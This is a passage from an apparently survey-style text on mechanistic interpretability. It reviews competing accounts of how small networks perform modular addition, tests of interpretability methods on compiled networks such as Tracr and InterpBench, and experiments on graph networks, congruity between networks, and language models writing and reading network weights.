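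But an appeal to grain can justify too many algorithms. The adjacent and alternate pairings both simplify a description that lists all four input bits, and any layer that keeps its inputs distinct contains those bits in some form. By that reasoning, such a layer would support both pairings and every other algorithm for the function. The pairings differ in whether later parts of the network respond to the result of a particular comparison and ignore the other differences between inputs. In the hand-built network of the previous section, the weights show that they do.

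## Reading the algorithm from the weights: modular addition

Researchers have to work out from a trained network's weights which intermediate results matter. They have done this most thoroughly for small networks that learn modular addition. Between 2023 and 2026 they published several accounts of how these networks work, most of which revised an earlier one.

### Numbers on a circle

Modular addition wraps around, as hours do on a clock face. With a modulus of 12, 8 + 6 is 2, because 14 is two more than 12. For any modulus p, the answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by p. The networks in these studies score each possible answer c and output the one with the highest score.

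The task becomes geometric if the numbers 0 to 11 sit 30° apart on a circle, so that adding numbers means adding angles. The number 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The total is 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, where 2 sits. A network that stores each point as a pair of coordinates, its cosine and sine, can add the angles with two identities:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

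The coordinates of 8 are (−0.5, −0.87) and those of 6 are (−1, 0), so the identities give (0.5, 0.87), which is the position of 2. A natural score for each candidate c is the cosine of the angle between c and this point. The score is 1 for c = 2, 0.87 for c = 1 and c = 3, and −1 for c = 8.

Successive numbers can also be several places apart on the circle. With a modulus of 113, for example, each number could be 14 places on from the last, and every number would still have its own place because 113 is prime. The number of places from one number to the next is the circle's frequency. A single circle separates the answers poorly when the modulus is large. With frequency 1 and modulus 113, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998. Adding the scores from circles with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 gives a total of 5 for the right answer and about −2 for its neighbours. In the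 formulas below, k is the angle between successive numbers on a circle, so the number a is at the angle ka.

### The clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113. It had four attention heads, followed by a layer of 512 hidden units. It soon memorised the training examples but failed on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. This delayed success is known as grokking. To explain it, the researchers worked out what the finished network does:

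1. The embedding, which is the table that gives each number its vector, places a and b on a few circles of different frequencies.
2. The attention heads and hidden units combine the coordinates into cos(k(a + b)) and sin(k(a + b)).
3. The output weights turn these into the score cos(k(a + b − c)) for each candidate c, and add up the scores from all the circles.

They called this procedure Fourier multiplication, but most later papers call it the clock.

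Much of the evidence comes from the weights. The embedding has substantial components at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and the later layers use five of these, the same five as in the example above. The weights from the hidden units to the scores reduce almost entirely to ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along each direction, cos(k(a + b)) or sin(k(a + b)) accounts for 93% to 98% of the variance in the hidden layer's activations.

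Nanda and colleagues also altered the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores substantially increased the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, and removing everything except those frequencies cut the loss by 70%. When they deleted only the ten directions from the hidden layer's activations, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability. The account also helped explain the timing of grokking. The circular mechanism developed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, before accuracy on unseen sums improved.

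These experiments show that the network depends on the five frequencies, but not how it carries out the second step. The identities require it to multiply a coordinate of a by a coordinate of b, whereas a hidden unit only adds up weighted inputs and replaces negative totals with zero. Attention can multiply, because it scales vectors by weights that depend on the input, and two of the heads approximately computed products of this kind. For the hidden layer, Nanda and colleagues described only the inputs and outputs. Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda nevertheless wrote in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that there was strong evidence that the network performs "a completely understandable algorithm".

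### The pizza

If the clock relies on attention to multiply, a network without adjustable attention should need another method. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Clock and the Pizza*, using a modulus of 59. They varied an attention rate, α, from 1, where the network learns its attention weights as usual, to 0, where the weights are constant and attention just adds the vectors for a and b. (Some later papers reverse these labels.) Networks at both ends of the range learned the task perfectly and placed the numbers on circles.

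The sum of the two vectors is twice their midpoint. For 8 and 6 on the twelve-hour circle, the midpoint is (−0.75, −0.43), which lies at 210° and 0.87 from the centre. Doubling 210° gives 420°, or 60°, the position of 2. In general, the midpoint lies at the angle k(a + b)/2, or in the opposite direction if cos(k(a − b)/2) is negative, and its distance from the centre is |cos(k(a − b)/2)|.

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. The midpoint of 1 and 1, which also add up to 2, is at 30°, directly opposite 210°. Doubling the angle brings opposite directions together, so both pairs lead to the same answer. These lines divide the disc into slices, and Zhong and colleagues therefore called the procedure the pizza. Its score for c is

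|cos(k(a − b)/2)| cos(k(a + b − c)).

The clock's score is only the second factor. The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, and it makes the pizza unreliable for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoints of 8 and 2 and of 9 and 3 are both exactly at the centre, although the sums differ. No two numbers are exactly opposite when the modulus is odd, but some pairs come close. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with only one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right. Using several circles helps because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

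The clock and the pizza have different intermediate results, so they are different algorithms by the standard applied earlier to the two XNOR pairings. For example, the clock produces the same point for 8 + 6 and 1 + 1, while the pizza first produces a different midpoint for each.

Zhong and colleagues used two measures to tell the clock from the pizza. Gradient symmetricity compares a score's response to small changes in the vector for a with its response to small changes in the vector for b. If the network uses only the sum of the vectors, the responses are identical and the measure is 100%. In the clock, the effect of changing one vector depends on the other, so the responses usually differ. Distance irrelevance measures how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to its variation over all pairs. A value near zero means that the score depends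 almost entirely on the difference, as the pizza formula predicts.

| | Constant attention (α = 0) | Learned attention (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Inferred procedure | Pizza | Clock |

As α rose, networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched at a higher α. Zhong and colleagues thought some networks near the boundary might use the clock on some circles and the pizza on others.

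Both measures describe how the scores respond to the input vectors, without examining any intermediate state. Zhong and colleagues identified the pizza algorithm by the pattern of its scores because many different circuits could produce that pattern. The two procedures cover only a minority of the networks they trained. About 34% of the one-layer transformers had embeddings circular enough to analyse, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain these arrangements.

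### How the hidden units double an angle

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) objected in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* that both earlier studies had treated the hidden layer as a black box. Zhong and colleagues knew that the layer doubled the midpoint's angle because they had run it on every pair of inputs, which is brute force in terms of compact proofs.

Yip and colleagues trained networks with constant attention and a modulus of 59, and studied one of them closely. Almost every hidden unit responded mainly to one circle. A unit's input weights give it an input phase φ, which determines the midpoint directions that activate it. The phase of its output weights was almost exactly 2φ. If the midpoint is at the angle s = k(a + b)/2, the unit's activation is proportional to ReLU(cos(s + φ)), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The unit's contribution to the score of each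 candidate c is proportional to its activation times cos(kc + 2φ).

Six units are enough to show how this works. Let their input phases be 0°, 60°, 120°, 180°, 240° and 300°. For 8 + 6 on the twelve-hour circle, s is 210°, and only the units with phases of 120° and 180° have activations above zero. Each has an activation of 0.75, because the midpoint's distance from the centre and the cosine are both 0.87. The score of c is therefore

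0.75 cos(30°c + 240°) + 0.75 cos(30°c + 360°) = 0.75 cos(30°c − 60°),

which is highest for c = 2. No unit has multiplied a coordinate of 8 by a coordinate of 6.

With only six units, the scores are uneven for some other sums. As the number of evenly spaced phases grows, the total approaches an integral over the whole circle:

∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) cos(kc + 2φ) dφ.

Substituting θ = s + φ turns the second cosine into cos(2θ − (2s − kc)), which expands to cos 2θ cos(2s − kc) + sin 2θ sin(2s − kc). The sine term contributes nothing, because ReLU(cos θ) is the same for θ and −θ while sin 2θ changes sign. The cut-off also removes the half of the circle where cos θ is negative, so the integral becomes

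cos(2s − kc) × ∫ cos θ cos 2θ dθ, with θ running from −π/2 to π/2.

The remaining integral equals 2/3. Since 2s = k(a + b), the result is (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c)), which is the required score. Without the cut-off, θ would run around the full circle and the integral would be zero, so the doubling depends on the nonlinear step. Multiplying this result by the midpoint's distance from the centre gives the pizza formula.

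A real network has a limited number of units at irregularly spaced phases. Yip and colleagues compare its computation to estimating the area under a curve with rectangles, one for each unit. In their main network, the estimate was off by 3% to 5% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency. They also bounded the error without running the layer on every pair. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so the widths and positions of the rectangles limit the error for all inputs at once, and computing this limit takes time at most proportional to the number of parameters. The bounds were between 48% and 70%, low enough to show that the integral describes something real about the layer. They are far above the true error because the calculation doesn't include the way errors cancel. The bounds also leave out some smaller terms, so they do not guarantee the network's answers.

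Yip and colleagues repeated the analysis on 150 more networks that differed only in their random seeds. In 100 of the 151 networks, every unit's main input frequency matched its main output frequency, and another 27 had fewer than ten exceptions among their 512 units. Of the 100 networks with no exceptions, 78 had output phases close to double the input phases at every frequency, but only 54 had roughly evenly spaced phases. These 100 networks had 358 circles in total, and the actual error was below 10% for 295 of them. Numerical integration is therefore common in networks of this design, but it doesn't describe all of them equally well.

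Other researchers have since reported a more general phase rule, in which a unit's output phase equals the sum of its phases for the two inputs, or 2φ when both are φ (*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, 2026). According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), the random starting weights determine which frequency each unit ends up with. Memana (2026) shows in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* that a network with only one hidden unit need not settle on a single frequency, so the pattern doesn't follow from the task alone.

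The pizza networks had another unexpected property. Yip and colleagues found that the clock formula fitted the scores of their main network better than the pizza formula, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.98 against 0.86. Yet this network's attention does nothing except average the two vectors. The explanation is that most units also respond weakly to a circle with twice their main frequency. This adds a term to the scores that is proportional to

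−cos(k(a − b)) cos(k(a + b − c)).

For 8 and 2, the pizza score is zero and this extra term is at its strongest. The term therefore compensates where the pizza score is weak and makes the total depend less on a − b. Zhong and colleagues had already found this term, which they called an "accompanying pizza", but they thought it played no significant role in the final predictions.

This result also weakens the original case for the clock. Nanda and colleagues showed that the clock formula explained 95% of the variance in their network's scores. But the formula can fit a network that works from midpoints just as well, so a good fit can't show that a network multiplies coordinates.

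### An approximate remainder theorem

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that all these networks share one abstract algorithm, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem says that if no two moduli share a factor greater than 1, the remainders for those moduli identify any whole number smaller than the product of the moduli. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 (7 × 13) that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13.

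A unit's frequency can sort numbers in a similar way. With modulus 66 and frequency 11, the numbers 0, 6, 12 and so on all fall on the same point of the circle, because 6 × 11 = 66. A unit that uses this circle therefore responds only to a number's remainder after division by 6. A set of numbers that share a remainder is called a coset. With modulus 67, the points no longer match exactly, and a unit with its peak at 0 has a value of 1 there, 0.996 at 6 and 0.98 at 12. McCracken and colleagues call a set of numbers with such close values an approximate coset. In their account, each frequency gives high scores to an approximate coset that contains the right answer, and adding the scores from several frequencies separates that answer from the others.

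They also proved that a network needs few frequencies. By their formula, seven frequencies chosen at random for modulus 113 give at least a 50% chance that the correct answer outscores every other by more than a quarter of its own score. For a modulus of a million, nineteen are enough. In trained networks, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, except in networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding, which tend to use every available frequency. When the modulus was 66, networks preferred frequencies that produce exact cosets.

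McCracken and colleagues found that a first-layer unit's total, before the cut-off, is approximately one wave in a plus one wave in b, with the same frequency. This held for transformers with constant and learned attention, and for networks with no attention. In most of the settings they tried, replacing first-layer units with these fitted waves didn't reduce accuracy. For later layers of transformers, the description also had to include waves in a + b.

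Nanda and colleagues had described the units with products of waves, but they had fitted the activations after the cut-off. Cutting off the negative part of a sum of waves creates product terms, as the integral above shows, so both descriptions can be roughly right.

The abstract algorithm is much less specific than the clock or the pizza. Its definition of an approximate coset puts no useful limit on the set's size, and the proof that units activate on such sets is short because any wave-like unit meets the definition. McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to breadth-first search, a graph-search method that programmers can implement with different data structures. They accept that the clock and the pizza could be two implementations of their algorithm, and in an appendix they place it at Marr's computational level. Their account describes something the networks have in common,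 but it does not specify which intermediate results a particular network produces.

### Does the clock occur in practice?

Much of the same team addressed that question in a follow-up, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They trained 703 networks of each of four designs on addition modulo 59. Two of the designs were the transformers with constant and learned attention. The other two had no attention; one added the vectors for a and b, and the other placed them side by side.

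They started from the finding that a first-layer unit's total is a wave in a plus a wave in b. If the two waves have the same phase, the units that share a circle can depend only on the sum of the two vectors, and plotting their totals for all inputs gives a filled disc, as in the pizza. If the phases are independent, the plot is a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, would give the outline of a circle because attention would already have added the angles, but this can't happen under the theorem's assumptions.

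The theorem alone does little to rule out the clock, because it assumes that the units contain no waves in a + b, and a network running the clock would have them. The experiments are more informative. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the networks Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of the clock and the pizza, and analysed a group of units with the same frequency in each. Both gave a disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation. In the larger set of networks, they recorded the inputs that activated each unit most. On a standard measure of distance, the distributions of these inputs differed by only about 0.03 between the two kinds of transformer, but by at least 0.17 between either kind and the networks that placed the vectors side by side.

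They concluded that both transformers implement the same algorithm and that the clock does not occur naturally. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* likewise describes the two as different parameterizations.

Their appendices support a weaker conclusion. The gradient symmetricity of the two kinds of transformer differed by 0.78 on the same measure of distance. They call this difference small in the text but very strong in the accompanying table. Gradient symmetricity misclassified some networks, but it captured a real tendency. Some units in the networks with learned attention also contained a wave in a + b before the cut-off, which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues interpret as attention acting as "a weak non-linearity". So learned attention does some of the multiplication that the clock requires, though far less than Zhong and colleagues supposed.

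*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examines image-generating networks that learn to add numbers shown as pictures. In these networks, the clock's identities describe the values in a feed-forward layer well even before its nonlinear step. This may be a counterexample to the claim that the clock never arises, but it isn't a clear one, because an earlier layer could have produced those values by either method.

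### Multiplication as addition

Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, found that networks that multiply modulo a prime also arrange numbers in circles, but in a different order from networks that add. Earlier researchers had looked for circles in the multiplication networks and found that they used every frequency, with no small set standing out, so these networks had seemed to work differently.

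The order comes from discrete logarithms. Modulo 7, the powers of 3, starting with 3⁰, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, which include every number except zero. The discrete logarithm of a number is its place in this list, counting from zero, so the logarithm of 2 is 2 and that of 6 is 3. Adding these logarithms gives 5, and 3⁵ is 5 modulo 7, which matches the remainder when 2 × 6 = 12 is divided by 7. Multiplication of the nonzero numbers modulo 7 is thus addition modulo 6 with the numbers relabelled.

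Nguyen trained a transformer to multiply modulo 113, copying the design and training settings of Nanda and colleagues, and analysed it in both orders.

| | Usual order | Order of discrete logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Key frequencies | None | 4 |
| Units tuned to a single frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |
| Concentration of the embedding in a few frequencies (0 to 1) | 0.07 | 0.58 |

This order comes from the arithmetic of the task. Nguyen did not fit it to the network, which matters because a researcher who can reorder 112 numbers at will could probably find patterns in many networks. The only choice is which number to take powers of, and changing it only renumbers the frequencies. The same pattern appeared for ten primes between 59 and 113, and for about 80% of random seeds with 113.

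Three of the four frequencies (2, 8 and 56) divide 112, so they sort the logarithms into exact cosets, much as McCracken and colleagues would expect. Frequency 56 only separates even logarithms from odd ones.

Nguyen calls the procedure a clock, but describes the hidden layer with the same identities that Nanda and colleagues used. The evidence shows that the network adds logarithms on circles, but not whether it does so by multiplying coordinates or by doubling the angle of a midpoint.

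### Rival algorithms or one algorithm?

Since 2023, nearly every account of the networks with circular embeddings has described the same first and last steps. The network first places its inputs on a few circles, and it finally outputs the right answer because that answer scores well on all of them. The disputes have been about the steps in between.

For networks with constant attention, the later work mostly adds detail to the pizza account. These networks must combine the two vectors by adding them, and numerical integration explains how the hidden units then double the angle. The two accounts are compatible, just as bubble sort can be described with or without its individual comparisons. The remainder theorem describes the same networks more coarsely.

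Zhong and colleagues inferred from the scores that learned attention multiplied the coordinates, but direct examination of the hidden units' inputs shows that it mostly does not. Nanda and colleagues had originally made a less specific claim, attributing the combined angle to attention and the hidden layer together. That claim still holds, but the trigonometric identities now seem to describe the result rather than the steps that produce it.

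An interchange intervention could test the remaining disagreement more directly. The test would use two pairs with the same sum but different distances between the numbers, and swap the network's states just after attention. If attention has already added the angles, the swap should change nothing. If the state is a midpoint, the top answer should usually stay the same, but its margin should change. The extra circles with doubled frequency would reduce the effect on the final scores, so the test would have to examine one circle at a time.

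The proposed procedures have discrete inputs and answers, but most of their intermediate results are positions on a circle or inside a disc, which vary continuously. None of the procedures resembles addition with digits and carries. Exact cosets come closest to symbols, because a unit that uses one responds only to a remainder, but addition networks with a prime modulus have no useful exact cosets. Researchers can name the networks' intermediate results and predict the effect of removing them, so it is reasonable to say that the networks run an algorithm, but the algorithm operates on angles and the hidden layer carries it out only approximately.

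## Tests on networks whose algorithm is known

Researchers kept revising their accounts of modular addition partly because they had no correct answer to check them against. Every method for finding algorithms in networks has this problem. For example, if researchers use a method and conclude that a trained network sorts numbers by counting, they can't check that conclusion without knowing how the network really sorts them. They can test the method by choosing a program, building a network that runs it, and checking whether the method recovers the program.

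### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights without training. The programs are written in RASP, a small language that Gail Weiss and colleagues designed so that its operations mirror those of a transformer. A RASP variable holds one value for each position in the input. Some operations change each value separately, as a transformer's hidden units do. Others give each position the average of the values at a set of positions chosen for it, as attention does.

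For example, one program computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. It marks each token 1 if it is an x and 0 otherwise, then averages the marks up to each position. For the input "xacx", the marks are 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the averages are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Another program sorts a list of different numbers. It counts how many numbers are smaller than each one and uses that count as the number's new position, counting from 0. For 30, 10 and 20, the counts are 2, 0 and 1.

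The compiler works out which operations depend on which and lists every value each variable can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and input length are limited. It then uses a library of hand-designed parts to convert each operation into an attention head or a group of hidden units. It arranges these in layers so that each comes after those it depends on. Every variable gets its own dimensions in the residual stream. The first program's residual stream has 14 dimensions, of which twelve encode the input, one holds the marks, and one holds the averages.

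Most weights in a compiled network are zero, whereas a trained network usually has few zero weights and stores many variables in overlapping directions. Lindner and colleagues tried to make their compiled networks more realistic by training a single matrix to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions, keeping all other weights fixed. The network for the first program still worked with six dimensions instead of 14.

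The compressed sorting network was also almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the original ones, where 1 means the same direction. The original network used a separate dimension for each possible target position, whereas the compressed one seemed to store the position as a single number. It may still have followed the same broad steps, counting and then moving the numbers, but its representation had changed, so the compiler's labels no longer described it exactly.

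### More realistic test networks

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained new transformers to imitate compiled ones. They first matched each head and each layer of hidden units in the compiled network to a component of the new one, and left some of the new network's heads unmatched. Training then penalised three kinds of error:

- a wrong output on an ordinary run
- a different output from the compiled network's after the same interchange intervention on matching components
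- any change in the output after an interchange intervention on an unmatched component

Earlier versions of this training lacked the third penalty, and Gupta and colleagues found that unmatched components then helped compute the output even when the matched ones passed every test. With the penalty, their 16 main networks scored perfectly on both kinds of intervention. The full collection has 86 networks, 85 of which come from RASP programs. In the example they show, the weights are distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained network.

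The algorithm in these networks is "known" in the sense of causal abstraction. The alignment map is fixed before training, so nobody can search for a convenient one afterwards. But the map covers only whole heads and layers, and doesn't specify how a head encodes its variable. When Gupta and colleagues set unmatched components to zero, some outputs changed, which they accept may mean that the circuits are "not entirely true". But these components may never naturally be zero, in which case the result is weak evidence of how the network normally works.

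This training fails for some programs. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports an attempt to add 30 programs to the collection. For 21 of them, the trained transformer failed to reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs, and one took too long to compile, leaving eight. The available test networks therefore over-represent programs that transformers can learn in this way.

The collection has helped show differences in how well circuit-finding methods work. One method, ACDC, tests connections by intervening on them, and another, subnetwork probing, learns which parts to switch off. Earlier comparisons used circuits that people had found by hand and showed little difference between the two, but ACDC was clearly better on these networks. A method that estimates each connection's effect from gradients did poorly, but a refined version did about as well as ACDC.

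Gupta and colleagues call their collection a worst-case test because, they argue, a method that fails on such small networks will not work on large language models. But they also found that gradients in these networks were unusually small, possibly because training had continued until the scores were perfect. The simple gradient method may therefore have failed because of how the researchers built the networks, and it might do better on ordinary ones.

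After finding a circuit, researchers still have to explain what its components do. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents attempt this for 84 of the networks. The agents received each circuit and some examples of its inputs and outputs, then proposed a role for each component and tested it with interventions. The best agent on each measure assigned 79% of the 163 components to the correct one of five broad roles, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common role, and described 83% of the tasks correctly. The agents' written descriptions of single components were weaker, with a best average score of 0.59 out of 1. Describing the task is easier partly because the examples alone may reveal it, whereas describing a component requires knowing how the network computes the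 answer.

### Compiled and trained graph networks

Networks that learned a task by ordinary training can also be compared with a known algorithm for that task. *Mind The Gap* (Saldyt and Kambhampati, 2025) makes this comparison for graph neural networks, which keep a vector for each node of a graph and repeatedly update it with information from neighbouring nodes. The paper uses three textbook algorithms. Breadth-first search explores a graph outwards from a starting node, one layer of neighbours at a time. Depth-first search follows one path as far as it goes, then backs up and tries the next. Bellman-Ford finds the shortest route from the start to every node by repeatedly checking whether a route through a neighbour is shorter.

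They compiled breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford into networks by calculating the weights directly. In the Bellman-Ford network, each node's vector has four entries: its distance from the start, whether the search has reached it, the previous node on its route, and its own label. At each step, attention selects the neighbour that gives the smallest total distance, ignoring neighbours that the search hasn't reached. The smallest version has about 500 parameters and runs the algorithm exactly. For depth-first search, they studied only trained networks.

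The training data included inputs, outputs and traces, which record an algorithm's intermediate states. Saldyt and Kambhampati measured how often a trained network gave the right output, how well it predicted the traces, and how closely its attention matched the attention the algorithm requires. The accuracies below are averages on graphs larger than those in training.

| Algorithm | Trained with traces | Trained without traces | Intermediate steps |
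|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 94.8% | 98.7% | Roughly as intended at first, then different |
| Bellman-Ford | 86.6% | 90.1% | Roughly as intended at first, then different |
| Depth-first search | 11.8% | 16.5% | Outputs mostly wrong |

No network learned every intended step of its algorithm. Networks trained on breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford mostly reached the right outputs by other steps, and a network's accuracy was not strongly related to how closely it followed the algorithm. Networks trained on depth-first search were about 99% accurate on graphs of the sizes they had trained on, but failed on larger ones. Showing networks the intermediate steps did not make them follow those steps, and networks that weren't shown them were slightly more accurate.

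The architecture can implement the first two algorithms, since the compiled weights run them perfectly. Saldyt and Kambhampati also trained 500-parameter networks from 1,024 random starts. The best Bellman-Ford network reached 59% accuracy, or 89% after they changed the design to make distances easier to track. They suggest that training favours algorithms that can do many steps in parallel, and depth-first search is thought to be inherently sequential. To rule out simpler explanations, they gave breadth-first search longer, one-neighbour-at-a-time traces and gave depth-first search simpler ones. Breadth-first search still reached 93%, against 12% for depth-first search. Three algorithms are a small basis for a general rule, and Saldyt and Kambhampati call the hypothesis preliminary.

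The evidence that the successful networks use other steps is also weaker than evidence from an intervention would be. A network may track which nodes it has reached without being able to report this in the format of the traces, as Saldyt and Kambhampati acknowledge. The attention measure compares a network with one way of running the algorithm, but the bracket-matching transformers described earlier solved the same task with very different attention patterns. In the standard design, the length of an edge affects a node's vector only through the attention weights, so a trained Bellman-Ford network may add up distances in its final output layers. Swapping the states that should hold the distances would test this more directly.

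### Do two networks run the same algorithm?

These comparisons all require writing down the algorithm first. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva ask whether one can tell that two networks share an algorithm without knowing what it is. They define an interpretation as a simpler causal model that abstracts the network. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They measure the degree of difference by how far an implementation of either interpretation can be from the nearest implementation of the other.

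Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva use samples:

1. Make a variant of network A by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task.
2. Check whether A's internal vectors are more similar to the variant's or to network B's. Similarity here means how accurately a linear map can convert one set of vectors into the other, in both directions.
3. Do the same starting from B, and repeat the whole procedure many times.

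If A and B share an interpretation, B should look like another variant of A, so A's own variant should be closer to A than B is in about half of comparisons. The congruity score is 1 in that case, 0.5 if a network's own variant is closer three-quarters of the time, and 0 if it is always closer.

They tested the procedure on the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs for it, four of which begin by sorting the list. One of these four sorts from largest to smallest and adds each number's position, counting from zero, so that a correct list gives 10 + 0, 9 + 1, 8 + 2 and so on, which all equal 10. The other two look for duplicates, for example by counting how many numbers are smaller than each one and checking whether two counts match.

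Sun and Toneva compiled each program and used the InterpBench method to train 100 variants of it, with two to six layers and vectors of 32 to 2,048 numbers. Congruity was high between networks built from the same program. It averaged 0.43 within the group of sorting programs and 0.01 between that group and the other two. The score therefore distinguished the programs and was higher for those that were more alike.

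They then tested trained language models on completing a sentence with the right name. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 models share one circuit for this task and that Pythia models share a different one. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, and 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier findings, but models in a family also share their training data and much of their design, which could explain why their internal vectors are similar. The compiled networks provide better evidence because networks of very different sizes ran the same program.

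Sun and Toneva also proved bounds that connect similar vectors to equivalent interpretations. Similar vectors guarantee similar interpretations only if each interpretation has a narrow range of implementations. A coarse interpretation, such as "it sorts the list somehow", has a wide range, so the guarantee is weak. The level of detail is implicit in the procedure, because it depends on which changes count as harmless when making variants. A high score doesn't reveal what the shared algorithm is. The procedure would be most useful for transferring an explanation from a small, already analysed network to a larger one.

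### Starting from an algorithm and limiting training

Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, distinguish interpreting a design from interpreting a particular set of weights. Generic algorithmic interpretability applies to every network of a given design. For example, engineers can model a network's layers on the iterations of a method that describes signals using a few elements from a dictionary. People may then say that the network carries out this method, whatever dictionary it learns. Specific algorithmic interpretability depends on the weights and identifies what a particular network computes. Training can destroy specific interpretability while preserving the generic kind, a discrepancy that Zhang and colleagues call the algorithmic alignment gap.

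When Saldyt and Kambhampati trained the compiled graph networks further, average accuracy fell from 100% to just over 80%, although some runs stayed at or near 100%.

Zhang and colleagues therefore start from an algorithm and limit how far training can move the weights. They classify images by texture using the scattering transform. This algorithm passes small wave-shaped filters, called wavelets, over an image. Each wavelet responds to detail of a certain size and orientation. The algorithm records the strength of the responses, applies more filters to the result, and averages over areas of the image. These averages estimate statistics of the texture, such as how often fine vertical stripes occur near coarser ones. A convolutional network can run the transform exactly if its weights are set to the wavelets.

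Training then adjusts these weights, with a penalty of λ‖θ − θ₀‖², where θ₀ is the starting weights, θ is the current weights, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on how much worse a network can do on new images than on its training images. The bound's main term is proportional to the distance R that the weights may move, divided by the square root of the number of training images. The bound is a reason to expect good accuracy from limited training, but it doesn't guarantee that the network still runs the algorithm.

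The results below are for a collection of varied texture photographs, using all the training data.

| Network | Test accuracy | Training accuracy minus test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed scattering transform, only the final classifier trained | 35.4% | 13.9 points |
| Same design as the next two, random starting weights | 34.1% | 65.2 points |
| Scattering transform as starting weights, no penalty | 43.3% | 48.0 points |
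| Scattering transform as starting weights, λ = 1 | 40.8% | 42.6 points |

Starting from the algorithm helped most when data was scarce. On satellite images, with 0.5% of the training data, the network that started from the transform and had no penalty reached 65%, compared with 45% for one with random starting weights and 28% for the fixed transform.

Zhang and colleagues examined the trained filters to check whether the interpretation still held. A wavelet's values must average to zero, and the typical filter that began as a wavelet stayed much closer to this than the typical filter that began with random values. It also stayed closer to the original family of wavelets, even when both kinds of filter had moved the same distance. With a penalty of λ = 1, the filters' orientations, frequencies and widths barely changed. Without a penalty, they changed considerably on three of the four datasets.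 The most accurate network on the texture photographs was trained without a penalty, so the evidence that it runs the original algorithm is weaker.

These checks support describing the trained network as a scattering transform with adjusted filters. They do not cover every change, since training also lets the network combine colour channels that the original transform processes separately. The researchers also did not intervene on intermediate results to see whether later layers still use them as the algorithm does. They claim only that the trained network "roughly retains the interpretation of the initial network".

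### From built networks to trained ones

Lindner and colleagues advise treating tests on compiled networks as "a minimum bar". Built networks can be much easier to read than trained ones, as a recent experiment with language models shows. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write the weights of a network that plays Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball against bricks. Astra did so in a single reply, without running any code. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights in such a network were nonzero.

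Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 then separately translated the network back into Python. They could analyse the weights with code but could not run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. This shows only that the programs and the network computed the same function in those states, but the two models also described the same steps, which matched the design Astra had given when it wrote the weights. In the first layer, two hidden units register the ball's direction, and four others compute where it will come down, allowing for bounces off the walls. The second layer then moves the paddle to that spot.

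Reading trained networks went less well. Goworek and colleagues invented three new games and trained networks to play them. Astra could work out from the weights where things were on the board, which a person can also see in a simple heatmap of the first layer. It mostly missed how the games worked, including which action did what. The comparison is loose because the games and questions were different, but it suggests that success on a sparse, deliberately designed network doesn't reliably predict success on a trained one.

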